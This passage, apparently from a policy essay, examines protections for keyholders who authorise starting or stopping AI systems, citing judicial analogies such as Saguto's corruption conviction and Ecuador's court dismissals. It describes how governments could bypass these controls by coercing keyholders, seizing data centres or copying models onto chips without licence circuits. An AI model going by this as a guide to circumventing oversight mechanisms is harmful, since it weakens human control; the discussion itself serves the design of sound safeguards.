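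An AI approval is harder to reverse, since a coercer may already have copied the model or used it to do harm. A captor who knows about duress codes may hold a relative until the system starts running. ASIS International's *Cryptocurrency Investors Up Security* describes kidnappers who held a crypto millionaire's father and cut off one of the father's fingers to make the son pay. Keyholders could also misuse a duress code by falsely claiming that they were forced to make an unpopular decision.

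Delays suit decisions to start a system, which can often wait a day, but would be dangerous for decisions to stop one. A sensible design might therefore let a few people stop a system quickly but require many to restart it. That would make it easier to coerce someone into stopping a system.

### Keyholders who abuse the protection

People with immunity, guaranteed pay and protection from removal may become careless or corrupt. Silvana Saguto began her career as a judge under Falcone's guidance and became famous for her part in the Maxi Trial. In October 2023 an Italian court convicted her of corruption, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime. A keyholder with a brave record might still take a bribe later.

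Making individuals impossible to remove can also endanger the whole group. Guim writes that in Ecuador, one judge's actions set off the attacks that led to the replacement of an entire Supreme Court. The constitution gave the judges life tenure, and because none of them could be disciplined individually, the president was more inclined to dismiss them all. Guim suggests that shorter terms might have protected the judges better, since a government gains little by removing someone who is about to leave.

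This supports giving keyholders fixed terms and a fair removal procedure, assessed by the same questions as a judge's removal. The terms should probably not be renewable, because keyholders who want another term have a reason to please whoever can grant it. But frequent turnover would mean less experienced keyholders and more former keyholders who know how the system works.

### Seizing the data centre instead

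A government might ignore the keyholders and send police to the data centre. If the company's software is the only thing enforcing the threshold rule, the government could order the engineers there to switch it off, and none of these protections would help.

Chips that need licences would make this harder. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes a design in which each security circuit generates a fresh random number, and a licence works only for that number. Police who seized the building could not reuse an old licence, and the chips would stop once they had used up their licensed computation. However, the government would have more reason to coerce the keyholders, because it could not run the chips without them. It could also copy the model onto chips without these circuits. Even if an international agreement required such features in new chips, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation,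 an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests, older chips would remain in use.

Hardware locks and personal protection therefore depend on each other. If the keyholders are unprotected, a coercer has a short list of people to threaten. Without the locks, the keyholders may have nothing to decide, however well they are protected.

### How far the evidence from courts applies

Some of the arguments against anonymous judges may not apply to AI keyholders. The Inter-American Court was protecting defendants, who risked prison and had a right to know who was judging them, while a training run usually has no defendant. If the keyholders refused a company's run, the company would still want to know whether one of them owned shares in a competitor, but a supervisory body could check that without publishing names.

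In other ways the comparison makes the protections look better than they are. Nine keyholders could not spread the burdens and risks as thousands of Polish judges did, and someone could threaten all nine on the same afternoon. Drills could show whether a duress signal works and how quickly substitutes can step in, but not how many of the nine would refuse under a real threat.
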